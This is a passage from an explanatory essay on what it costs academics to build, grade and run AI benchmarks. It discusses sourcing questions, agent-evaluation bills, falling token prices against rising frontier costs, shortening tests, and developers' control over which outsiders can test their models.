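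Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start. The promise matters because such tests depend on experts who are willing to write questions for little or no pay. Some may have contributed to FrontierMath because they wanted an independent warning of dangerous abilities, and they would have reason to refuse next time. A university group that takes a developer's money could lose similar contributors.

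### Cheaper sources of questions

Tests built from unsolved problems don't need reference answers, and models can't have memorised the solutions because none exist. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is one such test. Each contributor supplies a problem and a program that checks proposed solutions. Burnham, who reviews all the problems, says the main difficulty is finding ones that are interesting, unsolved and possible to check with a program.

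Mathematicians also publish many conjectures, statements they believe but can't prove. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) introduces OpenConjecture, a collection of these conjectures. They cost almost nothing to write, but somebody has to check the models' proofs. A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because a conjecture may be false or far too hard for anyone to prove.

Mathematicians have another supply of questions in their own unpublished work. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) uses ten questions that came up in the research of the project's 11 members, nearly all of them at universities. The members already knew the answers, which they published in encrypted form and revealed in February 2026, about a week after the questions. They produced this material in the course of their normal work, whereas a company would have to pay leading mathematicians for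 it.

The team treated the first ten questions as an experiment and didn't grade the answers. For the second batch, in June, it asked other mathematicians for problems and turned the project into a formal benchmark. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports tests of four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic scaffolds built around publicly available models. One came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, one from the University of California, Los Angeles, and one from Princeton.

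Grading was harder than finding the questions. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the team paid expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days, whereas a normal review of a mathematical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, a team member, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". The graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. Because some proofs were borderline, the best system's score is six or seven out of ten and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's is four or five.

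With ten questions, each score has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so chance could explain the order of these two systems. First Proof is good evidence that academics can still find hard questions cheaply. To measure small improvements, the team would need many more questions, and grading costs would rise in proportion.

A computer can also generate tasks. For ArxivMath, a language model writes questions from the abstracts of new papers and rejects abstracts that don't contain a self-contained problem. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, has models rebuild existing programs, as ProgramBench does. The original program supplies the correct output for any input, so nobody has to write an answer key. Choosing a larger program can make the test harder.

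MirrorCode also shows the limits of this approach. Adamczewski meant it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before its release. The hardest task they had definitely solved has about 16,000 lines of code in the original version, and Adamczewski guesses that a programmer without AI would need several weeks for it. The tasks cost almost nothing to write, but the largest can be very expensive to run. Models can use hundreds of millions of tokens on them, or even a billion. At Claude Opus 4.1's 2025 price of $15 per million input tokens, a billion tokens cost $15,000, before any discount for repeated text.

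### What it costs to run an agent benchmark

The best public accounts of testing costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They paid about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, each a single attempt at one task. The average attempt cost $1.84, but a benchmark can contain hundreds of tasks.

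The cost of attempting every task in a benchmark once varies enormously. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, compiled these figures from HAL:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that require web research) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (coding) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
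| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |

The much-quoted figure of $2,829 for GAIA is therefore about twenty times the median, and it leaves out discounts for repeated text. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the agent that cost $2,829 to test answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. Ndzomga puts the median cost of testing one agent on all the HAL benchmarks in the study at about $800, which most research groups could afford.

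The scaffold can affect the cost of a test as much as the model does. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their scores were only two percentage points apart. When models were allowed to reason for longer, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. A group that publishes its highest score without the cost encourages others to spend money for little gain.

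Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected those tests to cost about $20,000. They also had to discard results they had paid for, after discovering that one scaffold's prompt contained real examples from TAU-bench. Setting up a benchmark could take a researcher a week, and running one could take weeks, until the team wrote shared software for the setup and spread the runs over hundreds of rented computers. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes funded the project, and OpenAI provided free use of its models.

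Measuring consistency, as Humanity's First Exam does, multiplies the cost. Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts per task would raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. On τ-bench, a customer service test, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it has to pass all eight. If the agent had the same 60% chance of success on every task, it would pass only 1.7% of them all eight times. It must therefore succeed very reliably on some tasks and rarely on others.

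Benchmarks that require agents to do research cost more still. In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. Hugging Face estimates that testing an agent once costs about $9,500, including grading, and that eight runs cost roughly $76,000. OpenAI offers a version that leaves out the experiments. It costs less than half as much but tests only whether the agent can write the code.

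Large static tests, in which models only answer questions, weren't always cheap either. Stanford's HELM project needed roughly $100,000 worth of computing to test 30 models in 2022, though that covered 42 sets of tasks.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Testing the best models keeps getting more expensive, even though AI companies have been lowering their prices. A test costs the number of tokens used multiplied by the price per token, so if the price halves but a new model uses six times as many tokens, the cost triples.

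Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends from April 2024 to November 2025. They used GPQA Diamond, problems in the style of the AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, and fitted this equation to the cost of running each test:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Among models with the same score, the cost changes by a factor of e^β₂ per year. It fell by a factor of five to ten per year, so β₂ was between −1.6 and −2.3. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of three to 18 per year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

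If a test costs $100 to run on this year's best model, a cheaper model could get the same score next year for $10 to $20, but testing next year's best model would cost $300 to $1,800. The lower price helps someone choosing software for an office, but a benchmark's authors have to pay the higher one to show that the newest models still fail their test.

The estimates are uncertain, especially for SWE-bench Verified, where Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 prices. The five- to tenfold fall applies only to the models that offered the best value at the time; others became cheaper more slowly. Still, the two trends clearly differ. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress came with higher spending per test.

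More recent prices suggest that running a benchmark once is still affordable. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what it cost in June 2026 to run three leading models on five agent benchmarks. Running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935 per model, and running all five benchmarks cost $2,700 to $5,700. A team developing an agent pays this repeatedly, because it may test dozens of versions.

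### How far a test can be shortened

As with AutoformBench, many items in a static test don't distinguish between the models. If a share p of models solve an item, its usefulness for comparing them is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p)

When a question is scored pass or fail, the variance in models' scores is 0.25 if half of them succeed and less than 0.05 if 95% do. Low-variance questions do little to distinguish models, so researchers can drop most questions and keep the informative ones. According to Hugging Face, one team estimated MMLU scores from 100 questions instead of 14,000, with an error of about 2%. Another cut the computation for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking.

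Agent benchmarks don't shrink nearly as well, because they start with far fewer tasks and each remaining task still needs a long run. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which would cut the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3 if all tasks cost about the same. Even in the hardest check, which used scaffolds that hadn't been used to choose the tasks, about 90% of all pairs of agents kept the same order as on the full benchmark.

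The short test predicted the scores themselves less accurately. When its tasks were chosen using results from one random group of agents and the predictions were for another, it explained only 54% of the variation in full scores. To see how the predictions can go wrong, suppose a benchmark has 30 easy, 40 medium and 30 hard tasks. Two agents each solve all the easy tasks and 36 of the medium ones, but the first solves no hard tasks and the second solves 20. Their full scores are 66% and 86%, yet both score 90% on the medium tasks alone.

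This is a serious drawback for a group that wants to influence developers, because the hard tasks are where the newest models can still improve. The method also needs enough medium tasks. SciCode had only four, too few for a reliable test.

Shi and colleagues save money within each task instead. Their software monitors an agent and stops it once the outcome seems clear, for example when the agent keeps repeating an edit that doesn't help. They trained it on more than 21,000 earlier runs and tested it on agents that weren't in the training data. It eliminated 13% to 26% of the steps and predicted the outcome correctly in 89% to 97% of cases. Scores changed by only one or two percentage points on average. On SWE-bench Verified it saved about 30% of the tokens, or a little over $200 on a $715 bill. A new agent that recovers from apparent failure more often than its predecessors might score lower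 than it would if allowed to finish.

If the two savings were independent, combining them at their best would make a test almost five times cheaper. That would help a lot, but researchers have made static tests 100 or more times cheaper. Running each task eight times would more than cancel the saving.

Researchers can also reuse results that somebody else has paid for. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combines published results from 24 benchmarks with new runs on six more. Testing five models on those six cost about $10,000, or about $333 per model per benchmark. The whole collection is public, so other groups can avoid repeating old tests, but it has no scores for new benchmarks or for models released later.

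### Models that outsiders cannot test

Money for inference doesn't help if a developer won't let outsiders use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations. A university group that was not among them could not run its own benchmark on the model and had to rely on the scores Anthropic chose to publish.

The First Proof team faced the same problem and decided to test only publicly available models. Howlett reports that companies' internal systems had done far better than their public models on the first batch. The second batch's results are therefore weak evidence of how capable the best systems were in June. The second batch also had stricter rules, and OpenAI was the only company that agreed to them.

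Restricted access to models also makes it harder to write questions. Authors who can filter their questions only with public models may keep many that an unreleased model can already solve, and they would find this out after paying for the whole test. Models that anyone can download are always available, but they usually trail the best ones by months.

Some outside testers get early access, but on the developer's terms. Several told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model, with a usage limit. If the limit is 200 agent runs a day, for example, one attempt at each of 500 tasks takes two and a half days, and eight attempts at each take 20 days. These constraints most affect the long, repeated tests that would show whether a model is reliable.

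Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because companies grant access to their models voluntarily. A group that publishes an embarrassing result may fear losing access to the next model, and free credits like those OpenAI gave HAL could create a similar dependence.

### Is inference still cheap?

Inference is still cheap for tests with short questions and answers. The 14 million tokens in MMLU's prompts would cost $210 even at Claude Opus 4.1's high price, although a model that reasons at length would cost more. A professor can pay this from an ordinary grant.

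The cost of running agent benchmarks depends on how often the group runs them. Running a leading model once through the five benchmarks priced in June 2026 costs less than $6,000. Testing ten such models eight times each would cost roughly $220,000 to $460,000. The earlier leverage example allowed $300,000 for building and maintaining a benchmark, so testing alone could use up that budget. Testing still costs far less than training a leading model, which Hugging Face puts at $50 million to $100 million, but academics have to pay for it out of grants.

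Inference may not be the largest expense in the most demanding tests. At the assumed $60 an hour, human grading for one model on GDPval costs about 20 times as much as the most expensive of those five-benchmark passes. A university group can keep its old cost advantage if it has hard questions from its own research and a program that can check the answers. It can also let developers pay to run the tests, which they can do on their unreleased models too, but then it has to trust the scores they report.
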